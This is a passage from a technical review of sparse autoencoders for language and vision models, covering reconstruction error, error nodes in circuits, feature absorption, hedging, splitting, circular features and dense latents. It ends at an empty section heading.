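The researchers tried to reduce the nonlinear error in two further experiments. In the first, they kept the autoencoder's directions but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. Total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. Poor choices of latents by the encoder therefore explain little of the nonlinear error, and any such error that the autoencoder introduces must come mainly from its directions or from the limit on how many can be active.

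In the second experiment, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 from reconstructions of the vectors that add up to that layer's activation. Each reconstruction explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself explained 50%, but they warn that this figure partly follows from how nonlinear error is defined.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* applied the same split to its autoencoders for medical text. A larger share of their error was nonlinear than in Gemma Scope, as expected if specialised training lets a dictionary learn features that were previously missing. The paper concludes that a reasonably sized autoencoder can learn all the features a narrow subject requires. This follows only if the remaining nonlinear error contains no missing features, which the split cannot establish.

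The linear error is a better place to start looking for displaced features than the nonlinear error. Least squares leaves the nonlinear error uncorrelated with every coordinate of the activation, so a linear probe on that error alone will not detect a property that is exactly a weighted sum of those coordinates. A nonlinear probe might detect such a property, and a linear probe might detect one that the activation encodes less directly.

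A sparse autoencoder is applied after the model is trained, so it cannot cause the model to hide features, and neither part of the error is evidence of hiding. At most, a large nonlinear error could be a sign that the model already stores some features in a form that is hard to read.

### Error nodes

Average figures for variance or prediction loss don't show whether the model relies on the error for any particular task. Shi and colleagues treat the variance that a reconstruction omits and the paths of influence that an explanation omits as separate measurements. Researchers measure the omitted paths by including the error in a circuit alongside the latents.

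Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this for subject–verb agreement in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They decomposed the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B at every layer, in the residual stream and in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. They treated every latent and every error vector at each token as a node in a graph. For a pair of texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", a node's importance is how much the probability of "are" relative to "is" changes when the model runs on the first text with that node's value taken from the second. They used gradients to estimate this for all the nodes at once, and kept those with the largest effects as the circuit.

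They judged a circuit by its faithfulness, for which they replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average preference for the correct verb form, and m(nothing) is its value when every node is set to its average value. A circuit that performs as well as the whole model scores 1. About 500 nodes accounted for most of Gemma's performance. A circuit made of neurons needed around 50,000 to account for half.

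The comparison is biased in favor of the latents, because an error node is an entire vector and can contain far more than a single neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different way of estimating each node's importance. The likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have computed, so anything a reconstruction drops there is lost to all later layers, whereas an MLP's output is one contribution among many.

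However, the error nodes alone were not enough for this task. Removing a few important nodes from the circuit destroyed the model's performance, even when Marks and colleagues left all the error nodes in place.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use error nodes slightly differently. In *Circuit Tracing*, they replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each transcoder latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For any single prompt, they add the error back at each layer so that the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original model.

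In the resulting graphs, error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, so they "pop out of nowhere". Influence can't be traced back past an error node, so modest errors make more of it untraceable when chains are long. In one example from a smaller model, the transcoder accounted for 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%. The traceable share was lower because separate transcoders produce longer chains, and each extra step can lead to an error node.

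The errors can also be largest where an explanation would be most valuable. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not explain the refusal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper on the same model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes are only one reason the rate was not higher, since the method also takes the model's attention patterns as given.

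### What the errors do in subject–verb agreement

In 2025 a small team looked more closely at the residual-stream errors in Gemma 2 2B. They used sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls" rather than the nearer noun. In the circuit that Marks and colleagues had published, many of the strongest error nodes were on the last word, across many consecutive layers. A latent for plural subjects was above them, in layer 18.

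Before testing the errors, the team had to correct the measure of faithfulness, a ratio that takes extreme values on sentences where the model has little preference for either verb form. When the team kept only the third of the sentences on which the model was confident, the faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Even that average was misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

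They then replaced the errors on the last word with their average values in every layer except the final two, which lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Next they restored selected latents to their values from an undamaged run. Restoring the plural latent alone was not enough, but restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the experimental setup. Restoring latents in layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

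So the model needs the earlier errors mainly to compute a few dozen latents in two later layers. Once those latents have their usual values, the errors matter much less. The remaining gap suggests that the errors also influence the answer in other ways.

The team's own hypothesis was cross-layer superposition, in which a model builds up a feature over several layers instead of computing it in one. At any single layer, the unfinished feature may be too weak or too irregular for an autoencoder trained on that layer to represent it with a latent, so it stays in the error until later layers complete it. This would explain why the important errors form a long run that ends shortly before the latents appear. To test the hypothesis, the team tried to train a single dictionary on many layers, but too many of its latents never became active.

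The errors might instead contain ordinary features that the autoencoders failed to learn. The team doubted this because about a dozen autoencoders in a row would have had to miss features used in a task as common as subject-verb agreement. But those failures would not be independent, because the residual stream carries a feature from one layer to the next and all the autoencoders had the same training objective. A feature too weak to be worth a latent in layer 12 will probably still be too weak in layer 13.

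A third possibility is that the errors contain older, cruder versions of features, which the model learned early in training and kept. These might well be too minor to get their own latents. It is harder to explain why removing them would almost destroy the model's performance, and the team considered this the main argument against the idea.

The least interesting explanation is that the errors contain nothing the model needs, but removing them gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, and those layers malfunction. Restoring the 25 latents would then work because it skips the malfunctioning steps. Small distortions could also add up, since each layer's reconstruction starts from one that is already damaged. A signal that kept 90% of its strength at every layer would have 43% left after eight. The team did find that removing the errors from a few neighbouring layers was fairly harmless,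 while removing them from layers 11 to 18 together cut faithfulness to about 0.3.

Two results count against this explanation, though neither is decisive. First, when the team swapped in errors from a sentence whose subject had the other number, the model shifted towards the other verb form, so the errors must contain information about the subject. That information could be there without any missing feature. If a latent for plural subjects is 10% too weak, the missing 10% is in the error, and it differs between singular and plural sentences. Second, restoring latents worked better when the team had set the errors to zero instead of to their averages. With 100 latents restored, the model recovered completely. The team had expected zeros to distort the activations more, so either distortion is not the main problem, or averages distort more than they seem to.

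The team also trained linear probes directly on the errors. At first, these probes did better than probes on the whole activation, but the advantage disappeared when the team used a more reliable training method.

### Would splitting the error settle it?

A reader of the study suggested repeating it with the linear and nonlinear errors restored separately. If restoring only the nonlinear error recovered performance, the main problem would probably be distorted input. If restoring only the linear error recovered it, the missing-feature explanations would look stronger, including the one about features spread over several layers.

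The experiment would be worth doing, but the toy cases show that it could overstate or understate how much of the error comes from missing features. Shrinkage counts as linear error even when no feature is missing, so one would first have to correct the strengths of the latents. Missing features that overlap with learned ones would partly count as nonlinear error. The split also cannot distinguish a feature that the autoencoders never learned from an unfinished one, because both could be linear.

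No published study appears to have run this test. The closest recent work, *ScopeSAE* (2026), divides the error differently. It trains an unusual autoencoder on the part of the activation that is relevant to prediction, and splits the error into a part aligned with the prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Predictions from the reconstruction were better than from the original activation, which the paper attributes to the removal of the perpendicular part. Adding back the aligned part lowered the loss by a further 0.111, so some of the error was useful information.

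*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) also studies subject–verb agreement, using six autoencoders at one location in Gemma 3 1B. It tests how well the effects of changing latents separately predict the effect of changing several together. The fraction of variance unexplained was almost useless for judging this. Its correlation with errors in predicting the direction of the combined effect was −0.11, compared with 0.43 for a measure of how poorly the separate effects add up. Autoencoders with smaller reconstruction error were therefore no more reliable as guides to how the model handles agreement.

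## Can readable latents conceal information they carry?

Information can be hard to find even when none of it is in the reconstruction error. People usually read a code by looking up the labels of its active latents, and they take an inactive latent as a sign that its feature is absent. *A is for Absorption* shows how this inference can fail for a feature that is easy to check, the first letter of a word.

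### The latent that misses "short"

The researchers prompted Gemma 2 2B to name a word's first letter, after examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They decomposed the activation on the word itself with Gemma Scope autoencoders. One autoencoder at layer 3 has a latent that is active on most tokens beginning with S, and anyone looking through its activating examples would label it "starts with S". But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the activation classifies it correctly.

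A different latent is active on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for the "starts with S" latent. But it is about five times as active on this token as the "starts with S" latent is elsewhere, so it adds about as much "starts with S" information to the reconstruction as that latent would have if it had been active.

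To test whether the model relies on this, the researchers switched off one latent at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the other letters. Switching off the "short" latent lowered it by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model's information about the first letter was therefore in the code, in a latent whose label describes only the word.

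### Why sparsity favours absorption

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and an autoencoder has a letter latent and a word latent. The autoencoder can keep the two features separate, or it can add the "starts with S" direction to the word latent's decoder direction and switch the letter latent off whenever the word is "short". The table shows the letter latent's activity first, then the word latent's.

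| Token | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "table" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "snake" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both versions reconstruct every token perfectly, but "short" activates two latents without absorption and only one with it. If 25% of tokens start with S and 5% are "short", absorption reduces the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. It therefore lowers the training loss of any autoencoder whose loss penalizes active latents. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but it can use the freed slot for another latent and reduce its reconstruction error.

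The researchers trained an autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbed version. It learned the features separately when they occurred independently.

Absorption doesn't require a strict rule linking the two features. In another run, the rarer feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time, and the common feature's latent had an activity of 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Partial absorption also occurred when the common feature varied in strength. Its latent was barely active alongside the rarer feature, and switched off completely when the common feature was at three-quarters of its usual strength.

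### How common is absorption?

To measure absorption, the researchers train a linear probe for each letter and choose the latent that best tracks the letter, adding more latents as long as each one clearly improves the classification. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the chosen latents are off. They count one of these tokens as absorbed if one other latent matters far more to the model's answer than the rest, and that latent's direction points at least slightly towards the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

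This measure is conservative because it misses cases where several latents absorb the letter together and cases where the letter latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical figure for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, and had 65,536 latents with about 40 active at once. Its absorption rate was 0.49, meaning that in roughly half the cases the letter was in the code but not under its own label.

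First letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since every word has a fixed spelling and a latent for a word always implies a letter. But Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption that involved meaning. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on a small language model of children's stories. The one with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the one with 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not activate on "Lily", because that name had its own latent. Someone reading the larger autoencoder's labels would learn more about "Lily" but would not learn that the model treats the name as female.

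*A is for Absorption* warns that this matters most when people need a latent to catch every case of something, such as bias or deception. The missed cases may be common ones, since a general "deception" latent could stop detecting a particular kind of deception if that kind is common enough to have its own latent.

### Latents that are too specific

Absorption leaves gaps in a general latent, whereas feature splitting replaces it with several narrower ones. One Gemma Scope autoencoder has a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L", but none for both. This is fairly harmless, because anyone looking for the letter will find both latents. Splitting is more of a problem if the model uses punctuation as a single category but the dictionary only has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks.

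Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied what a larger dictionary adds. They inserted latents from one autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. A latent brings new information if the error falls, but if the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the similarity of decoder directions as a shortcut.

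When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure". The rest, more than half of the larger dictionary, mostly described what the smaller one already covered, but with fewer latents active at once. A larger dictionary therefore partly extends the smaller one's description and partly rearranges it.

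Some of the rearranged latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. Sparsity favours the larger dictionary, which has no latent for blue on its own, even though colour and shape are independent and the model may handle them separately.

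To look for such composites, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 49,152 latents, it described each latent's direction using about 4 of 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

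The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the other four candidates were random, so they were usually unrelated to the correct one.

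Many latents share structure with others, but this doesn't prove that the model has no separate feature for Einstein. A model could have such a feature and still place it close to "scientist" and "German" because it uses all three in similar ways. The decomposition would look much the same. The 45% of the variance in the directions that remains unexplained could also include something specific to each latent.

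### When the dictionary is too small

Absorption, splitting and composition all get worse in larger dictionaries, but smaller ones have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. If two features tend to occur together and only one has a latent, that latent will mix in part of the other feature.

Their simplest case has two perpendicular features of length 1, called "animal" and "dog". "Animal" appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with "dog" on another 10%, and "dog" never appears alone. The autoencoder has a single latent, with the same direction in its encoder and decoder. If this direction is exactly "animal", the reconstruction is perfect except on inputs with a dog, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the direction 17 degrees towards "dog" makes the reconstruction slightly worse for other animals but much better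 for dogs. This lowers the average error to 0.07, so training produces the tilted latent.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here, because the tilted latent is active on exactly the same inputs. A stronger penalty can help if the features are only loosely correlated, because the tilted latent then sometimes activates for "dog" alone. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent mixes in a negative amount of the missing one, and the penalty again has no effect.

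A person would still label this latent "animal", but its activity is 0.96 for other animals and 1.25 for dogs. A linear readout of the latent now explains 30% of the variance of "dog", up from 17% without the tilt, while the share for "animal" drops from 100% to 98%. So hedging adds information about dogs to the code, but that information is in the strength of a latent whose label doesn't mention dogs.

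To detect hedging in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents on the same 250 million tokens. If an old latent had mixed in a missing feature, a new latent for that feature should remove it from the old one. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions. They looked at decoders because absorption changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

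At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this measure was highest for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as dictionaries grew but had not reached zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. The measure shows that hedging happens in real models, but it does not measure how many labels hedging makes wrong.

### Are the most active latents the least readable?

An autoencoder can score well on average even if its most important latents are poor, because the usual scores weight all latents equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested this on more than 600 autoencoders. They ranked the latents in each by dominance, a latent's average share of the code's total activity. In a typical autoencoder with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active ones made up 7.8% of the activity on an input, and in some autoencoders they made up over 30%.

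Zhang and Wang also changed the usual test of whether a latent has one meaning. In the usual test, a language model reads an explanation of the latent and predicts where the latent is active. Suppose a rare latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but the explanation mentions only Socrates. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so the explanation will look perfect. In the new test, the model sees three texts on which the latent has low, medium and high activity, and has to put them in order. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six.

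The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on this test, and the rest scored 64.1%. The dominant latents did worse in 65% of the autoencoders. The gap was largest for BatchTopK, at 5.9 points, and was not significant for JumpReLU or a related design called Gated. The gap persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that were active equally often.

Zhang and Wang also counted pairs of latents with nearly the same decoder direction. Dominant latents were in 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average latent. In one autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" and a latent for possessives such as "whose" were almost never active on the same token. But adding either latent's decoder direction to the activation raised the probability of "aim" as the next token by a similar amount. Someone reading the labels would think these latents had different roles, though their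 effects on the model are similar. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. It is roughly the reverse of composition, since one direction is divided among several labels.

An average gap of 2.3 points is modest, and a latent may score low because its one meaning is hard to put into words, not because it has several. But Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in artificial data with known concepts, where they didn't need a language model as a judge. A bigger weakness is that their dominance ranking measures how active a latent is, not how much it affects the model's output, so it does not establish that dominant latents contribute most to the model's computation, as they describe them.

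The choice of score can also make latents look more coherent than they are. In vision models, some researchers score a latent by using a separate model to measure how similar the images that activate it are. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, show that this score depends heavily on the separate model, because some models represent almost all images as similar. They propose comparing which other latents are active on the same images. In one example, a latent responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The similarity score ranked it above another mixed latent that looked more coherent, and their score reversed the order.

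### Do nested and tree-structured dictionaries help?

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, to prevent absorption. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

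In the example with "short", the letter latent would be in the small dictionary and the word latent only in a larger one. If the letter latent switches off for "short", the small reconstruction contains neither feature and has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 if the latent stays on. The sparsity gained through absorption now comes with a larger error. The table compares the two designs with about 40 latents active.

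| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

A language model could explain Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents about equally well, but the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in Matryoshka directions and 55% in BatchTopK directions, so the Matryoshka latents also seem less composite.

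The loss of 2 percentage points leaves slightly more of the activation in the reconstruction error, which no label describes. This may have little effect on the model's predictions, since both kinds of reconstruction degraded them about equally when more latents were active.

Hedging is a more serious problem. The small inner dictionaries are narrow autoencoders, and Chanin and colleagues argue that they hedge for the same reason other narrow autoencoders do. Even if the full dictionary has a latent for dogs, the innermost dictionary reconstructs its input better when its "animal" latent also includes some of the dog direction. They suggest adjusting the weight of each nested dictionary in the loss to balance hedging against absorption, but expect some of both to remain.

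Bussmann and colleagues also found a trade-off between absorption and prediction when they varied the design. Giving the larger dictionaries more weight improved prediction but increased absorption. Using ten nested dictionaries instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made prediction and interpretability worse. By their figures, the design is still worthwhile, because it removes nine-tenths of the measured absorption for a small loss of accuracy. But no one has yet measured the added hedging on the same scale as absorption, so we can't say how much of the problem has only shifted from absorption to hedging.

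Matryoshka training does not remove the other problems either. In Zhang and Wang's test, dominant Matryoshka latents scored 4 points below the rest. Hedging might contribute, since latents in the inner dictionaries are active most often, but BatchTopK had a larger gap without nesting. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that redundant and composite latents remain, and that the latents vary between training runs. To address this, they train repeatedly, each time keeping the latents that matter most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds, they had a stable core of 197 latents, and new autoencoders built around it did better on several benchmarks.

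*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further by building the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent below the top level can have a parent, and it can be active only when its parent is. If the "starts with S" latent is the parent of the "short" latent, it must be on whenever the "short" latent is. Training also adds up reconstruction errors level by level, as in the Matryoshka design, and periodically moves unused latents to parents that need more children.

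On GPT-2 small, the tree design roughly matched Matryoshka on absorption, splitting and interpretability, and was slightly worse on composition. It reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK, which suggests that avoiding absorption doesn't have to worsen reconstruction, at least in a small model. However, it had more latents that were never active.

The tree also depends on each latent having the right parent. Cao and colleagues found that some parents and children in their trees had unrelated meanings. Each latent also has only one parent, but a latent for "Einstein" belongs under scientists, Germans and words starting with E. The parent rule can protect only one of these, unless they lie on the same branch.

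### Is any of this hiding?

None of these effects changes the model, and a linear probe on the whole code can recover most of what the labels miss.

| Effect | What the labels miss | What a linear probe on the code can use |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | "Short" starts with S | The letter latent plus the latents for individual words |
| Splitting | A comma is punctuation | The sum of the latents for each mark |
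| Composition | A blue square is blue | The sum of the latents for blue shapes |
| Hedging | The animal is a dog | The strength of the "animal" latent, which gives only part of the answer |

Absorption meets one condition for hiding, since the experiment with "short" showed that the model uses the information. But the autoencoder has not made the information harder to recover with a linear probe on the activation. Nor has it made the information harder for a person to read, since a person could not have read the first letter from the raw activation. Hedging fits the definition even less well, because any information about dogs that is missing from the code is in the reconstruction error.

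A person could see from the labels of a 300-latent dictionary that the model treats "Lily" as a female name, but could not see this from the labels of a 1,000-latent dictionary for the same model, although its code still contained the information. The extra latents made this fact harder to read only for someone who relies on the labels, and they changed only the description of the model, not the model itself.

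The probe is a weaker safeguard than the table suggests, because training one requires someone to have already thought of the property and collected labelled examples of it. People often use sparse autoencoders to find properties they haven't thought of, and then they have only the latents' labels to rely on.

Examining a latent's direction as well as its examples might help. The meta-SAE's decomposition of the Einstein latent included "words starting with a capital E", although no one had supplied examples of spelling. This is the kind of general feature that a specific latent absorbs. *A is for Absorption* lists meta-SAEs among the most promising ways to reduce the problem.

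## Are some features the wrong shape for a sparse code?

Absorption and hedging can happen even when every feature in the model is a single direction. Sparse autoencoders are built for such features and work best when each one is rarely active. Some features seem to be neither single directions nor rarely active, and a sparse code describes them badly even if the model stores them plainly and even without absorption or hedging.

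### The circle of weekdays

The best-known example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped autoencoder latents by the similarity of their decoder directions and looked at what each group reconstructed on its own. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

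Something described by two coordinates may be two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature, as latitude and longitude could be. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never present together. A circle is irreducible because its second coordinate must be zero when its first is at the maximum, so the two are not independent, and most points need both coordinates however the axes are rotated.

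Models also use the circle. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle and setting everything else in it to its average shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. Places between the days were meaningful too, with "very late on Monday" lying towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" towards Sunday.

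They found only a handful of such features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed the rest.

### How single directions tile a circle

On a circle of radius 1 where every angle is equally common, four latents pointing east, west, north and south can reconstruct every point exactly, but almost every point needs two of them. Alternatively, evenly spaced latents can each cover their own arc of the circle. Only one is then active at a time, but the squared error is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the point and the nearest latent.

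| Latents on the circle | Active at once | Average squared error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 18% | 50% |
| 7 | 1 | 6.4% | 19% |
| 14 | 1 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 28 | 1 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

If the training loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, seven tiles have a lower loss than the exact solution whenever λ is above 0.064, and 28 tiles do whenever λ is above 0.004. A dictionary with spare latents therefore tends to tile. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches the extreme case by a different argument. With no limit on width, the best dictionary gives every ray of data (every direction from the origin) its own latent. Each point on a circle is on a different ray, so the circle would be split into infinitely many latents.

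Suppose seven latents point at the seven days. The code reconstructs the days exactly, but a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday loses 19% of its squared length. The "Monday" latent is active at 0.90 instead of 1, and it would also be at 0.90 for a point equally far towards Sunday, so the code can't distinguish late Monday from early Monday. A linear probe on the activation could still recover the exact position, so the missing distinction is in the error. About 94% of that error is nonlinear, which is one more reason not to assume that nonlinear error is free of missing features.

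A person reading the labels would see seven separate facts. No two of these latents are active together, so no single code connects them. Their directions also do little to show how the days are related. The cosine similarity is 0.62 between Monday and Tuesday but −0.90 between Monday and Thursday, which makes Thursday look like Monday's opposite.

### Curves in real dictionaries

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies features like this in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations for dates, ages, temperatures and colours seem to lie near manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces. By the paper's definition, an autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. In shattering, separate latents cover separate regions of the manifold. In dilution, many overlapping latents cover it together, and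 no small group is enough to reconstruct it.

They trained five designs of autoencoder and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Adding latents to a group kept improving its reconstruction of a manifold even when the group already had far more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, a pattern called dilution. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. Someone who saw the labels "years ending in 7" and "the 1980s" would have little reason to suspect that the years form a single curve through time.

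The researchers compared five measures of how closely two latents are related, to see which could group the latents that belong to the same manifold. Similarity of decoder directions failed to separate days, colours and temperatures. Measures based on which latents are active together worked better, including one that also detects latents that exclude each other. Engels and colleagues, however, found their circles through decoder similarity. Their method could link Monday to Thursday through the days in between, whereas the later test compared only three latents per manifold.

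So most of the information about a curve is in the code, but it is spread across a group of latents. Engels and colleagues confirmed this for layer 8 of Mistral. When they intervened in the plane they had recovered from autoencoder latents, the effect was about four-fifths as large as when they intervened on a circle fitted directly to the activations.

### Blocks of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) addresses features that may not fit a single latent by replacing single latents with blocks, each a small group of directions. Its block-sparse featurizers limit how many blocks are active but let every coordinate inside an active block vary freely. The size of a block's activity indicates whether a concept is present, and the position inside the block indicates which version of it.

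On artificial sums of known curves and lines, the best-matching block recovered 93–97% of a feature's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Part of this gap was inevitable, because a single direction can reproduce at most half the variance of a circle. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) made the comparison fairer by grouping the autoencoder's latents after training.

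| Method | Variance recovered, independent features | Variance recovered, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 36% | 36% |
| Latents grouped after training, best method | 65% | 59% |
| Blocks | 77% | 77% |

Grouping closes much of the gap when features occur independently, but less of it when they tend to occur together, because their co-occurrence causes grouping errors.

Fel and colleagues also compared the methods on DINOv3, a vision model, by counting the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks need fewer bits than single latents, and much of the reduction comes from identifying which ones are active. Picking 2 three-dimensional blocks out of 100 takes about 12 bits, while picking 6 latents out of 300 takes about 40, although both then require six values. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Blocks allowed up to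 16 dimensions still used only about three on average.

Their most striking case is InceptionV1, an older image model with a well-known family of neurons that detect curves at different orientations. Sparse autoencoders had found more of these detectors, each covering its own range of angles. A single block stayed active for all orientations and represented the full circle of angles.

Blocks do not always capture one feature each. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested them under ideal conditions, with enough blocks of sufficient size and the correct number active, but some curves were still split between two blocks. Every curve fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so the splits came from the training rather than the design. Changing how blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, however, most features were still split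 among several blocks. In other cases, up to three unrelated one-dimensional features shared a block that was larger than any of them needed. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) likewise warns that training may not put a concept in one group even when the group has room for it.

### Latents that are nearly always on

The other assumption is that features are rare, but many autoencoders have latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these dense latents were a fault of training.

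Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions that an autoencoder's dense latents covered from the activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left, and it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder did learn dense ones. Training for longer did not get rid of dense latents.

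This shows that something in the activations leads the autoencoder to learn dense latents, but constant noise would give the same result. The latents' functions are better evidence. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which matters for nearly every prediction. One latent near the end of the model is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Removing the direction of another changes how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are.

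Dense latents often come in pairs with opposite directions. A latent's activity can't be negative, so a quantity that varies above and below its average needs one latent for each side. Dorrell shows that the standard training loss produces such pairs for dense data on a single line, so a pair reflects the training method rather than two opposing concepts in the model.

Nobody has found a consistent label for some of the pairs. In one text, a pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along several such directions while it generated text. A language model then judged which side of the pair each continuation resembled. It was undecided in at most 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. The researchers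 suggest that these directions mark whichever topic is current, in which case no fixed label could be correct, but they can't exclude a general meaning that nobody has recognised.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

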